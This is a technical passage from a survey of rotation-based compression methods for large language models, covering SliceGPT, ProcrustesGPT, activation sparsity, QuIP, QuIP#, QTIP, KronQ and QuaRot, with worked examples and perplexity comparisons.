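The perplexities in the table have the same weakness, because the calibration and test text both came from WikiText-2, with the calibration text taken from its training portion. Thrash and colleagues instead calibrated SliceGPT on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. With 20% slicing, LLaMA-2 7B then had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 14.68, compared with 6.64 in the original paper. Both groups used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the amount of text can't explain the gap. The implementations may differ in other ways, but the most likely cause is that PCA ranks directions by how large the activations along them are on the calibration text, so a direction that matters for encyclopedia articles can rank low when the calibration text is of another kind.

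SliceGPT also does much more damage to some newer models. Moriello and colleagues ran it at 25% with WikiText-2 calibration, using 128 sequences:

| Model | Original perplexity | After 25% slicing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.47 | 7.50 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 13.73 | 120% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.75 | 19.13 | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 21.53 | 29% |

Slicing degrades Llama 3.1 8B far more than LLaMA-2 7B, although the two are close in size. Qwen3-1.7B is also recent but degrades less, so a model's age alone does not explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the 2024 results are a poor guide to how slicing would affect a current model.

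### Is a weak direction an unimportant one?

PCA measures how large the stream is along each direction, not how later blocks use it. In the two-token example, suppose a later block has the reading weight (1, −1). This block uses only the deleted direction, which had just 2% of the total squared size. After dividing each vector by its length, the original model computes −0.2 for the token (3, 4) and 0.2 for (4, 3), while the sliced model computes 0 for both.

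Ashkboos and colleagues also tried deleting directions at each block until a fixed share of the variance was gone, rather than deleting the same number at every block. Blocks with many low-variance directions could then lose more of them. With about a quarter of the width removed overall, this improved perplexity for all four OPT models tested but worsened it for all three LLaMA-2 models. For example, perplexity fell from 9.75 to 9.63 for OPT 66B and rose from 6.84 to 7.63 for LLaMA-2 7B. Apparently, a given share of variance does not matter equally at every depth of a LLaMA-2 model.

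*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no directions are safe to discard. In GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 768 coordinates, keeping the top 256 principal directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 145. This is weak evidence against SliceGPT, because the cut removes two thirds of the directions. Preserving most of the variance is also easy here, since two directions held 90% of it after the third block. Salfati also reports that the model's output is about equally sensitive to noise along every direction. If that were true in general, variance would be a good way to rank directions, because they would differ little in sensitivity.

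Thrash and colleagues tested the assumption directly by measuring sensitivity and including it in the choice of directions. They start from the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. If a small change δ is made to a token's vector, the divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

½ δHδᵀ

where the matrix H describes how strongly the output reacts to changes in each direction. They estimate H from gradients on calibration text and average it over tokens. Deleting a direction u then has an expected cost proportional to

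(uᵀCu) · (uᵀHu)

with C now averaged over tokens. The first factor is the variance along u, and the second is the sensitivity of the output to changes along u. A direction with variance 4 and sensitivity 0.1 costs 0.4, while one with variance 1 and sensitivity 2 costs 2. SliceGPT would delete the second of these, although deleting it does five times as much damage.

Replacing H by the identity matrix gives SliceGPT's criterion. For several directions at once, the columns of a matrix U, the quantity to minimize is Tr(UᵀCU · UᵀHU), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Unlike SliceGPT's criterion, this has no direct solution in terms of eigenvectors. Thrash and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvectors of τC + H/τ with the smallest eigenvalues for five values of τ, and keep the set with the smallest trace. For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration took 74 minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with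 63 for SliceGPT.

The paper compares the two criteria on five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, at four slicing levels. Its own criterion gave lower perplexity in all twenty cases and higher average accuracy in nineteen. The largest gains came at high compression. With 30% slicing, perplexity for Llama 3.2 3B was 30.14 instead of 57.17. Accuracy improved much less, by at most about three percentage points. Since the two methods differ only in which directions they delete, these results are good evidence that variance alone doesn't fully measure a direction's importance.

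Even with better-chosen directions, deletion raises perplexity from the original model's 11.76 to 30.14. Thrash and colleagues ran 10,000 further optimization steps on their selected directions at each place where they cut, but this changed the results only slightly. The remaining damage therefore probably comes from the approximations in the formula they optimized or from deletion itself, rather than from a poor search.

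Their tests also suggest that question sets like those in the SliceGPT paper understate the loss. At 30% slicing, SliceGPT left Llama 3.1 8B with 79% of its original average accuracy on common-sense and knowledge questions, but only 62% of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The output-aware method kept 81% and 65%. For GSM8K, both methods used questions with assistant responses as calibration data, so the drop isn't due to calibrating on ordinary web text.

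### Keeping every direction

Deleting a direction forces an entire row or column of the rotated weights to zero. Grishina and colleagues also use rotation invariance, but they keep the full width of the stream and replace each matrix with one that needs fewer numbers. One of their formats is a sum of Kronecker products. The Kronecker product of matrices A and B is a large matrix made of copies of B, each multiplied by one entry of A. Two 64 × 64 matrices produce a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so 8,192 numbers determine about 16.8 million entries. A single product is too restrictive to fit a trained weight matrix, so they add several together.

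ProcrustesGPT looks for the rotation that makes the weights easiest to approximate in this form. For each junction between a writing matrix W_out and the reading matrices W_in that follow it, it minimizes

‖X_out(W_out Q − Ŵ_out)‖² + λ‖X_in(W_in − QŴ_in)‖²

where Ŵ_out and Ŵ_in are the compressed matrices and X_out and X_in are their inputs on calibration text. The two terms measure the errors in what one block writes and in what the next block reads.

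The algorithm alternates between two steps. With Q fixed, it finds the compressed matrices closest to the rotated weights. With the compressed matrices fixed, it finds the rotation that brings the weights closest to them. This second step is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution when the inputs are ignored. The algorithm first repeats both steps on the weights alone, then refines the result with the inputs included. For LLaMA-2 7B, the refinement lowered perplexity from 11.98 to 6.54.

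SliceGPT is a special case of this scheme in which the compressed writing matrix has columns of zeros and λ is 0. Because λ is 0, the error in what the next block reads does not affect the choice of rotation.

Grishina and colleagues compared the methods at about 25% compression of each matrix, with the same WikiText-2 calibration text:

| Model | Original perplexity | SliceGPT | ProcrustesGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
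| OPT 13B | 10.13 | 11.12 | 10.67 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.47 | 7.60 | 6.54 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 4.88 | 6.60 | 5.71 |

The difference in accuracy was larger. LLaMA-2 7B averaged 64.6% on five question sets with ProcrustesGPT and 54.6% with SliceGPT, compared with 69.0% for the original model. ProcrustesGPT removed 15% of the model's weights and SliceGPT removed 16%, which is too small a difference to explain the gap in accuracy.

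These gains are weaker evidence about variance than the output-aware experiment, because ProcrustesGPT changes the format of the compressed matrices as well as the criterion. They do suggest that removing whole directions is an inefficient way to save weights at this level of compression. The advantage disappears at higher compression. In a separate comparison that left the embedding and output head uncompressed, ProcrustesGPT with Kronecker products had a perplexity of 19.55 on LLaMA-2 7B after removing 36% of the weights, while a pruning method called DISP-LLM had 10.92.

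SliceGPT also has the practical advantage of producing ordinary smaller matrices, which standard software already multiplies quickly. ProcrustesGPT still needs full-width residual matrices. Grishina and colleagues point out that these remain orthogonal, so each can be stored with d(d−1)/2 numbers instead of d². Slicing destroys the orthogonality, so SliceGPT can't store its residual matrices this way.

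### Choosing different coordinates for each token

SliceGPT deletes the same directions for every token, even though a direction that is weak on average may be strong for a particular token. Activation sparsity avoids this by keeping all the weights and setting the least important entries of each token's vector to zero while the model runs. The model can then save computation by skipping the weights that would multiply those entries. The stored model does not get smaller.

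A PCA rotation suits this purpose because it concentrates most of a typical vector's size in a few coordinates. *LaRoSA* (2025) gives each layer its own rotation, fuses it into the weights and adds matrices on the residual path, much as SliceGPT does. *RoShift* (2026) starts from the PCA of the activations, then includes the weights that multiply them in the calculation. It uses one rotation for all the matrices that share an input.

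The weights matter because errors from different coordinates can reinforce each other. Zeroing an entry changes the output by that entry times its row of the weight matrix. If two zeroed entries are both 1 and their rows are the same vector of length 1, the total squared error is 4, although zeroing either entry alone would cause a squared error of 1. If the rows are orthogonal instead, the squared errors add, for a total of 2.

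WINA therefore rotates with the singular vectors of a weight matrix, which makes the matrix's rows orthogonal, and keeps the entries of the rotated vector with the largest product of entry size and row length. *TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) explains this choice and builds on WINA by varying the number of zeros across tokens and blocks. The orthogonality is exact only for the matrix that supplied the singular vectors. The query, key and value matrices share the same input vector, so one rotation generally can't make the rows of all three orthogonal.

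Agarwalla and Lin compared these two methods with TEAL, which zeroes every entry below a threshold and does not rotate. With 70% of the entries set to zero, LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, was 15.85 with TEAL, 10.72 with WINA and 10.15 with TopK-Guided. On Llama 3 8B, WINA's perplexity was 27.78, worse than TEAL's 24.09. TEAL and WINA also select entries by different rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rotation. Agarwalla and Lin estimated the savings by counting skipped operations and did not measure running time.

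One proposal is to combine activation sparsity with rotation-based quantization, on the grounds that both rely on the same invariance. This may be difficult because a fused rotation can serve only one of the two purposes. Sparsity works best when a few coordinates are large and the rest are close to zero, while rounding to a few bits works best when all coordinates have a similar size.

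## Spreading out large weights before rounding: incoherence processing

Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) used random rotations in *QuIP* to even out each weight matrix before rounding it to as few as 2 bits per weight. They named this incoherence processing. The method treats one weight matrix at a time and leaves the activations at 16 bits.

### What rounding costs a layer

QuIP writes inputs as columns, so a layer with an m × n weight matrix W turns the input x into Wx. Replacing W by a rounded matrix Ŵ changes the output by (Ŵ − W)x. QuIP tries to keep the average squared length of this change small:

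E‖(Ŵ − W)x‖² = tr((Ŵ − W)H(Ŵ − W)ᵀ), where H = E[xxᵀ]

E is the average over calibration tokens. H is SliceGPT's matrix C averaged over tokens, not the sensitivity matrix that Thrash and colleagues call H. An error in a weight changes the output more if the weight's input is usually large, and errors in two weights can cancel if their inputs are correlated.

Suppose a layer has one output and weights (0.4, 0.4). Its two inputs are always equal, either both 1 or both −1, so all four entries of H are 1. Rounding each weight to the nearest integer gives (0, 0), so the output is off by 0.8, a squared error of 0.64. If we instead round the first weight to 0 and add the lost 0.4 to the second, the second becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The output is then off by only 0.2, a squared error of 0.04.

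GPTQ, a widely used method from 2022, does this for whole matrices, one column at a time. Chee and colleagues derived their own version, proved that it is equivalent to GPTQ, and analysed its error. It factors H as

H = (L + I)D(L + I)ᵀ

where D is diagonal and L has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. The entries of L determine how much of each column's error to pass on to later columns. When rounding to integers, the average error is (m/12) · tr(D), compared with (m/12) · tr(H) for round-to-nearest. In the example tr(H) is 2 and tr(D) is 1, so passing errors on halves the average error. Chee and colleagues also proved that no other rule of this kind does better if it chooses L from H alone.

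The proof allows rounding to any integer, but a real grid has only a few levels. Chee and colleagues constructed a case in which a limited grid makes GPTQ worse than round-to-nearest, but reported that this does not seem to happen in practice.

### Two kinds of incoherence

A weight matrix is μ-incoherent if every entry satisfies

|W_ij| ≤ μ‖W‖ / √(mn)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The largest entry is then at most μ times the root-mean-square entry. The smallest possible μ is 1, when all entries have the same absolute size, and the largest is √(mn), when only one entry is nonzero. Since the largest entry sets the step, the step grows in proportion to μ and the squared rounding error in proportion to μ².

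H is μ-incoherent if no entry of its eigenvectors is larger than μ/√n in absolute value. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which weight errors are expensive. If H is diagonal, these directions are the coordinate axes and μ has its largest value, √n. In that case D equals H, and GPTQ gains nothing over round-to-nearest because an error in one column cannot offset an error in another. If H is incoherent, each expensive direction involves many columns, which gives GPTQ many chances to offset an error. Chee and colleagues proved that

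tr(D) ≤ (μ²/n) · (tr H^½)²

where tr H^½ is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues. If only k eigenvalues are nonzero, the right side is at most (μ²k/n) · tr(H). With n = 4,096, k = 100 and μ = 3, GPTQ's average error is at most 22% of the error of round-to-nearest.

Real inputs come fairly close to this situation. In OPT models with up to 2.7 billion weights, most H matrices had fewer than a quarter of their eigenvalues above 1% of the largest one. The incoherence assumption is necessary because some diagonal H has any given list of eigenvalues, so no bound based on eigenvalues alone can show an advantage for GPTQ.

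Li (2026), in *How Much Does Random Rotation Help GPTQ?*, calculated how much GPTQ still loses after a random rotation by using the same step for every column, compared with WaterSIC, which gives each column its own step. On 96 H matrices from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, rotated GPTQ needed a median of 0.04 extra bits per weight for the same error, and at most 0.36. The worst possible matrices with the same ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue would need 2 to 5 extra bits, so these real layers are far from the worst case. GPTQ performs worst in the basis of H's eigenvectors, which is the basis PCA produces. These results apply to high bit rates and variable-length codes, and Li warns against carrying them over to fixed 4-bit formats.

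### Rotating both sides of one matrix

To make both matrices incoherent, QuIP draws two random rotations, U of size m × m and V of size n × n. It replaces W by UWVᵀ and H by VHVᵀ, which is the H of the rotated inputs Vx. An error E = Ŵ − W in the original matrix corresponds to UEVᵀ in the rotated one, and its cost is

tr(UEVᵀ · VHVᵀ · VEᵀUᵀ) = tr(UEHEᵀUᵀ) = tr(EHEᵀ)

The first equality uses VᵀV = I. The second holds because moving U from the front of the product to the back leaves the trace unchanged and produces UᵀU = I. The objective is therefore the same in both coordinate systems. The result of rounding does depend on the coordinate system, so QuIP rounds UWVᵀ, whose entries are more even in size.

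During inference the model rotates the input by V, multiplies it by the rounded matrix and rotates the result by Uᵀ. Without rounding, this would give

Uᵀ(UWVᵀ)(Vx) = Wx

The layer thus receives its ordinary input and returns its ordinary output, apart from rounding error. No rotated vector reaches the rest of the network, so QuIP does not need computational invariance. Gains, LayerNorm, rotary encoding and activation functions don't restrict the choice of rotations, and every matrix can have its own U and V. Even the down-projection, whose input allows no fused rotation, needs no special treatment.

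Incoherence processing adds two online rotations for every weight matrix and every token. In Chee and colleagues' implementation, OPT-66B took 81 milliseconds per token with QuIP and 53 with GPTQ. QuaRot later avoided most of these online rotations by fusing them across the network. Someone who only wants a smaller file can avoid them by regenerating U and V from a random seed and undoing the rotations once after loading, but each weight then takes up 16 bits in memory again.

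### Hadamard matrices

A random orthogonal rotation of a vector with 4,096 entries takes about 16.8 million multiplications, as many as a square weight matrix of that width. Hadamard matrices make this far cheaper. All their entries are 1 or −1, and their rows are orthogonal to each other. The usual construction, which *QAM-W* (2026) also uses, starts from A₁ = [1] and doubles the size at each step:

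A₂ᵦ = [Aᵦ Aᵦ; Aᵦ −Aᵦ]

Dividing by √d turns a d × d Hadamard matrix into a rotation. For d = 2 this is the matrix Q from the earlier examples, and for d = 4 it is

½ · [1 1 1 1; 1 −1 1 −1; 1 1 −1 −1; 1 −1 −1 1]

The doubling structure allows a fast algorithm, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, which consists of rounds of sums and differences. For the four weights (8, 0.5, −0.5, 0), the first round combines neighbours. The first pair gives 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 and 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, and the second pair gives −0.5 and −0.5. The second round combines entries two places apart, so 8.5 and −0.5 give 8 and 9, while 7.5 and −0.5 give 7 and 8. The result, in order, is (8, 7, 9, 8), and dividing by √4 gives (4, 3.5, 4.5, 4).

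Transforming a vector of length d takes log₂ d rounds of d additions or subtractions each. For d = 4,096, this is 12 rounds and about 49,000 operations. Only the final scaling uses multiplication.

Rounding the four weights to 4 bits shows the benefit:

| | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to round | (8, 0.5, −0.5, 0) | (4, 3.5, 4.5, 4) |
| Step | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | 4.5/7 ≈ 0.64 |
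| Stored integers | (7, 0, 0, 0) | (6, 5, 7, 6) |
| Recovered weights | (8, 0, 0, 0) | (7.71, 0.64, −0.64, 0) |
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Rotating first keeps the two small weights from being rounded to zero and shifts some of the error to the large one. Rotations preserve lengths, so the squared error is the same before and after rotating back.

A fixed Hadamard matrix can also create an outlier where there was none. The 4 × 4 matrix is its own inverse, so it turns (4, 3.5, 4.5, 4) into (8, 0.5, −0.5, 0). *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) describes this as interference, where several large entries have signs that match a row of the matrix and their contributions to one output add up. The remedy is to multiply each entry by a random sign first. With four entries of similar size, half of all sign patterns still match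 a row or its negative, but with d entries only 2d of the 2ᵈ patterns do, which is a negligible share when d is in the thousands. Random signs followed by a Hadamard matrix form a randomized Hadamard rotation, usually called a randomized Hadamard transform in the literature.

### From QuIP to QuIP#

The original QuIP did not use Hadamard matrices. To save computation, it built U and V as Kronecker products of two smaller random rotations. For a vector of length 4,096, it arranges the entries in a 64 × 64 table and multiplies the table by a 64 × 64 rotation on each side, which takes about 524,000 multiplications. Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024), in *QuIP#*, replaced these products by randomized Hadamard rotations and proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rotated matrices are incoherent with

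μ_H = √(2 log(2n²/δ)) and μ_W = 2 log(4mn/δ)

The proof relies on the random signs. After the rotation, each entry of a vector x is a sum of terms ±xⱼ/√d with independent signs, and such a sum is very unlikely to be many times larger than its typical size. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and δ = 0.01, the bound on μ_H is about 6.6 and the bound on μ_W is about 45, compared with largest possible values of 64 and 4,096. The bound on μ_W is loose, since a matrix of that size with Gaussian entries would have a μ of about 5.5.

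For the Kronecker construction, the bound on μ_W grows with the square of the logarithm. The Hadamard version therefore has a tighter bound, and it also needs fewer operations, each of which takes less compute. If one also rounds the activations, the kind of random rotation affects accuracy too.

The construction by doubling produces only sizes that are powers of 2, but Hadamard matrices of some other sizes exist. The feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-2 70B have 28,672 hidden units, which is 1,024 × 28, so QuIP# combines a Hadamard matrix of size 1,024 with one of size 28. If no suitable factors exist, it uses a randomized Fourier transform. The Fourier transform gave slightly higher perplexity, for example 8.30 instead of 8.22 for LLaMA-2 7B at 2 bits.

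### Results at 2 bits

Chee and colleagues tested incoherence processing with several rounding methods. On OPT-30B, which has a WikiText-2 perplexity of 9.56 before compression, they obtained the following at 2 bits:

| Rounding method | Without incoherence processing | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 41,547.8 | 12.04 |
| Greedy adjustment of single weights | 4,816.6 | 11.59 |
| GPTQ | 71.70 | 11.48 |

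All three produced usable models only with the processing, and the choice among them then hardly mattered. At 4 bits, GPTQ had little to gain from the processing, with a perplexity of 9.59 without it and 9.60 with it. For LLaMA-2 70B at 2 bits, perplexity fell from 123.9 with GPTQ to 6.33 with QuIP, compared with 3.32 for the original model.

Rotation accounts for only part of these gains. QuIP's processing also rescales the columns of W and sets the range of the grid from the typical size of the weights instead of the largest one. In a separate test on OPT-350M at 3 bits, average perplexity over three text collections was 42.28 with rotation alone and 32.62 with rescaling alone. Using both gave 31.32, and adding the new grid range lowered it to 26.36. Shuffling the coordinates before applying the Kronecker rotations also lowered the perplexity of OPT-125M at 2 bits by 74.

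### Codes for Gaussian weights

After a random rotation, each weight is a sum of many small contributions with random signs, so its distribution is close to a Gaussian. One can therefore choose the set of rounded values in advance to suit a Gaussian and use it for any model.

Rounding weights one at a time wastes bits on combinations that rarely occur. For a group of eight weights, the points of an ordinary grid fill a cube, while Gaussian weights form a round cloud that rarely reaches the corners. QuIP# rounds eight weights together to one of 65,536 points, which takes 16 bits, or 2 per weight. The points lie within a ball and come from the E8 lattice, which gives the densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions. Because the lattice is so symmetric, QuIP# can reconstruct all the points from a table of 256 entries and a few sign flips.

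*QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended this to 256 weights at a time. A table of all possible groups would be too large to store, so QTIP uses trellis coding, a technique from signal processing. It stores the weights as a single string of bits. Each weight depends on a window of 16 bits, and the window moves by 2 bits from one weight to the next. Every weight can therefore take one of about 65,000 values but adds only 2 bits to the string. Neighbouring weights share 14 bits, so QTIP can't choose their values independently. It uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the string with the smallest total error, in time proportional to the number of weights.

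Some versions of QTIP compute each value from its window instead of looking it up in a table, using a formula that scrambles the bits into a pseudorandom, roughly Gaussian number. This works only because the rotated weights resemble independent Gaussian samples. For Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the mean squared error at 2 bits is 0.118 for the best one-at-a-time rounding, 0.089 for QuIP#'s code and 0.069 for QTIP's. The theoretical minimum is 0.063.

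The next table shows WikiText-2 perplexities for LLaMA-2 at 2 bits, measured on passages of 4,096 tokens. The original values are therefore lower than those for 2,048 tokens elsewhere.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 5.12 | 4.57 | 3.12 |
| QuIP | not reported | 13.5 | 5.90 |
| QuIP#, one weight at a time | 11.2 | 7.04 | 4.58 |
| QuIP#, E8 code | 8.22 | 6.06 | 4.16 |
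| QuIP#, E8 code and fine-tuning | 6.19 | 5.35 | 3.91 |
| QTIP, no fine-tuning | 6.82 | 5.52 | 3.90 |
| QTIP, fine-tuning | 5.86 | 5.11 | 3.70 |

Tseng and colleagues credit the Hadamard rotation for the improvement from the second row to the third. The QuIP values come from another group's paper, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. For the 7B model, better codes and fine-tuning lowered perplexity by another 5 points. Rotation is therefore only part of what made 2-bit models usable, though the Gaussian codes depend on it.

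These methods also speed up text generation. When a model generates one token at a time, most of the time goes to reading weights from memory, and weights stored in fewer bits take less time to read. On a consumer GPU, LLaMA-2 7B produced 106 tokens per second with 2-bit QuIP# and 33 at 16 bits.

Llama 3 was harder to compress. With 2-bit QTIP, the perplexity of the 70B base model rose from 2.59 to 4.97, and its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 86.9% to 35.2%. The larger, instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B scored 81.4% on the same questions before quantization and 81.1% at 2 bits. The loss at 2 bits evidently depends on the model as well as the code.

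### Is a randomized Hadamard rotation random enough?

In high dimensions, a random orthogonal rotation gives any vector nearly Gaussian coordinates. Ben-Basat, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantizing With Randomized Hadamard Transforms* that a single randomized Hadamard rotation does not always do so. For example, it turns (1/√2, 1/√2, 0, …, 0) into a vector whose entries are all 0 or ±√(2/d). This vector is highly incoherent, since its largest entry is only √2 times the root-mean-square entry, but its entries are far from Gaussian.

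The difference matters for a quantizer designed for Gaussian inputs. One such quantizer, DRIVE, keeps only the sign of each rotated entry and one scale for the whole vector. After a random orthogonal rotation, it loses about 36% of the vector's squared length. In the example, it loses 50%, because half of the rotated entries are zero but still receive a sign.

Ben-Basat and colleagues proved that two successive randomized Hadamard rotations remove the problem for quantizers that treat each entry separately. The first spreads out the vector, so that for a unit vector the sum of the cubed absolute entries is on average at most about 2.3/√d. After the second, every entry is a sum of many small terms with independent signs. A quantitative form of the central limit theorem then shows that the probability of an entry falling below any given threshold differs from the Gaussian value by at most 1.28/√d,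 or 0.02 for d = 4,096. Quantizers that round several entries together also require the entries to be nearly uncorrelated, and three rotations are enough to achieve this.

Three fast rotations still take far less computation than one random orthogonal rotation. Ben-Basat and colleagues also give a quick test, based on the sum of cubes and the largest entry, for whether a particular vector needs more than one fast rotation.

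QuIP# and QTIP use codes designed for groups of Gaussian weights but apply only one randomized Hadamard rotation to each side of a matrix. In the worst case, this does not make the weights look Gaussian, since a matrix with a single nonzero entry becomes one whose entries all have the same absolute size. Trained weight matrices look nothing like that, and the results above suggest that one rotation per side works well for them. Other quantizers may not need the weights to look Gaussian. *DASHQuant* (2026) proves that after one such rotation, when the number of levels is large, its quantizer's mean squared error for any vector is within a factor of about 2.7 of the theoretical optimum for Gaussian inputs. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), TurboQuant has a guarantee with about the same factor, but for random orthogonal rotations.

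### Weighing the outputs

QuIP's objective counts an error in any output of a layer equally, even though some outputs affect the model's predictions much more than others. Lee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KronQ*, add a second matrix to account for this:

tr(H_G (Ŵ − W) H_X (Ŵ − W)ᵀ), where H_G = E[ggᵀ]

H_X is the same matrix as QuIP's H, and g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the layer's output. If the loss is ten times as sensitive to one output as to another, an error in the first adds a hundred times as much to the objective as the same error in the second. Setting H_G to the identity gives QuIP's objective.

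In LLaMA-2 7B, H_G was very coherent, with eigenvector entries of up to 0.99. After a randomized Hadamard rotation of the outputs, no entry was above 0.10. QuIP and QuIP# already rotate both the inputs and the outputs, although Lee and colleagues present rotating the outputs as an extension of earlier methods. The second reason for rotating the outputs is new, as is rescaling each output based on its gradients. The rule for passing errors from column to column does not depend on H_G, so the rounding itself takes no extra work.

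At 2 bits with ordinary one-at-a-time rounding, KronQ reached a WikiText-2 perplexity of 8.19 on LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 12.30 for QuIP# without its E8 code or fine-tuning. On the 70B model, KronQ was slightly worse, at 5.14 compared with 4.87. KronQ used WikiText-2 for calibration, which favours it on this test.

Much of the improvement on the 7B model comes from GPTAQ, a successor to GPTQ that corrects for errors from earlier layers. KronQ builds on GPTAQ, and its perplexity was 10.18 when it used plain GPTQ instead. When Lee and colleagues processed only the inputs, perplexity was 8.46, close to that of the full method, but it was 180.43 when they processed only the outputs. The difference was much smaller for LLaMA-3 8B, with perplexities of 12.56 for inputs only, 14.55 for outputs only and 11.92 for both.

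## Rotating activations and the key-value cache: QuaRot

QuIP needs two online rotations per weight matrix, or 14 per layer in a Llama model, because each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks have seven matrices in total. QuaRot, by Ashkboos and colleagues, combines QuIP's random rotations with the computational invariance from SliceGPT, which lets it merge most of the rotations into the weights in advance. It also rotates the vectors that the weights multiply, so the model can round them to 4 bits too, without keeping any channel at higher precision.

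### One token through a layer

LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream, 32 attention heads of 128 coordinates each, and 11,008 hidden units in each feed-forward block. QuaRot folds the RMSNorm gains into the weights and multiplies a randomized Hadamard rotation Q into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. A token's residual vector x therefore reaches each layer as xQ.

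At the start of the attention block, the model normalizes xQ and rounds the result to 4 bits, using a separate step size for each token. It bases each step size on 90% of the token's largest absolute value, which clips the most extreme entries but rounds the others more finely. The chip then multiplies these integers by the 4-bit query, key and value matrices.

The value matrix already contains a 128 × 128 Hadamard rotation for each head, so the values come out rotated. The model rounds them to 4 bits and stores them in the key-value cache. Each head's vector has its own rounding grid, which runs from the vector's smallest entry to its largest instead of being centred on zero.

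**Queries and keys.** Rotary encoding prevents a similar fusion of the query and key rotations into the weights. The model therefore applies the rotary encoding first, then multiplies each head's query and key by a 128 × 128 Hadamard matrix. It stores the key at 4 bits and keeps the query at 16. The two rotations cancel in the dot product, so no weight matrix has to undo them.

QuaRot rotates and caches the keys after rotary encoding, so for each new token the model rotates only that token's query and key. If the model cached the keys before rotary encoding, the queries would need no rotation, but for every new token it would have to undo the rotation of all the cached keys and encode their positions again.

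After the attention weights have averaged the values, a head with large outputs can still stand out from the others. QuaRot then rotates across heads, mixing the first coordinates of all 32 heads with each other, then the second coordinates, and so on. This rotation has to come after the averaging because each head has its own attention weights.

With two heads of two coordinates, for example, suppose the unrotated output is (8, 0) for one head and (0, 0) for the other. The rotation within heads turns this into (5.66, 5.66) and (0, 0), and the rotation across heads then gives (4, 4) and (4, 4). For LLaMA-2 7B, the two steps together are one Hadamard rotation of all 4,096 coordinates:

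H₄₀₉₆ = (I ⊗ H₁₂₈)(H₃₂ ⊗ I)

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product and I is an identity matrix. The output matrix is multiplied by the inverse of this rotation on one side and by Q on the other, so the block adds zQ to the stream.

In the feed-forward block, the model again normalizes the stream, rounds it and multiplies it by the gate and up matrices. It applies the activation function to the gate output and multiplies the result by the up output, entry by entry, at 16 bits. Before rounding the product, it applies a Hadamard rotation H to all 11,008 hidden coordinates. The down matrix has become HᵀW_down Q, so Hᵀ cancels H and Q puts the output in the rotated coordinates of the stream.

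The stream itself stays at 16 bits throughout. Only the normalized copies that the blocks read are rounded.

Liu and colleagues later labeled four of these five rotations R1 to R4. The rotation across heads has no label because their method, SpinQuant, does not use it.

| Rotation | Size in LLaMA-2 7B | Computed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, residual stream | 4,096 | In advance | Normalization without gains commutes with rotation |
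| R2, values within a head | 128 | In advance | Attention mixes tokens, not a head's coordinates |
| Across heads | 32 | Online | Heads can mix only after each has averaged its values |
| R3, queries and keys | 128 | Online | Rotary encoding comes between the weights and the dot product |
| R4, down-projection input | 11,008 | Online | The activation function and the gating act on single coordinates |

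### Counting the online transforms

Ashkboos and colleagues say that QuaRot adds one and a half Hadamard transforms per layer at run time. The full transform is R4, and the half is the rotation across heads, which completes the transform of the attention output because the rotation within heads is already fused into the weights. In LLaMA-2 7B, the rotation within heads accounts for seven of the fast transform's 12 rounds, leaving five for inference.

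The count leaves out the online rotations of queries and keys. Liu and colleagues count four online transforms per QuaRot layer, presumably one each for the queries, the keys, the attention output and the down-projection input.

R4 takes the most computation because it is the widest and because its width, 11,008, is not a power of 2. As in QuIP#, one can combine two smaller Hadamard matrices, here of sizes 64 and 172. The combined transform takes about 2 million operations per token. The method depends on this fast algorithm, because an unstructured rotation of that width would take 121 million multiplications, compared with 45 million for the down-projection itself. Agarwal, Astra and colleagues (2024) estimate in *HadaCore* that with full matrix multiplications for the rotations, the linear layers of an 8-bit LLaMA-2 7B could take 110% of the compute of the unquantized layers.

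### Results in 2024

Ashkboos and colleagues reported the following WikiText-2 perplexities for LLaMA-2. Quantized rows use 4 bits unless marked otherwise. OmniQuant learns clipping thresholds and scaling factors, and QUIK keeps 256 outlier channels at higher precision.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 35.88 | not reported |
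| OmniQuant | 14.26 | 12.30 | not reported |
| QUIK | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
| QuaRot, RTN weights | 8.37 | 6.09 | 4.14 |
| QuaRot, GPTQ weights | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |
| QuaRot, RTN weights, 8 bits | 5.50 | 4.90 | 3.33 |

The SmoothQuant and OmniQuant figures come from the OmniQuant paper and use round-to-nearest (RTN) for the weights, so the fairer comparison is with the RTN version of QuaRot, which still has much lower perplexity. Atom came much closer to QuaRot. It keeps 128 outlier channels at higher precision and uses a separate quantization step size for each group of 128 entries. With the same groups, QuaRot had a perplexity of 5.93 on the 7B model and Atom 6.03, and the two were equal on the 13B model. At that time, rotation's main advantage over the best mixed-precision method was that it needed no special treatment of outlier channels.

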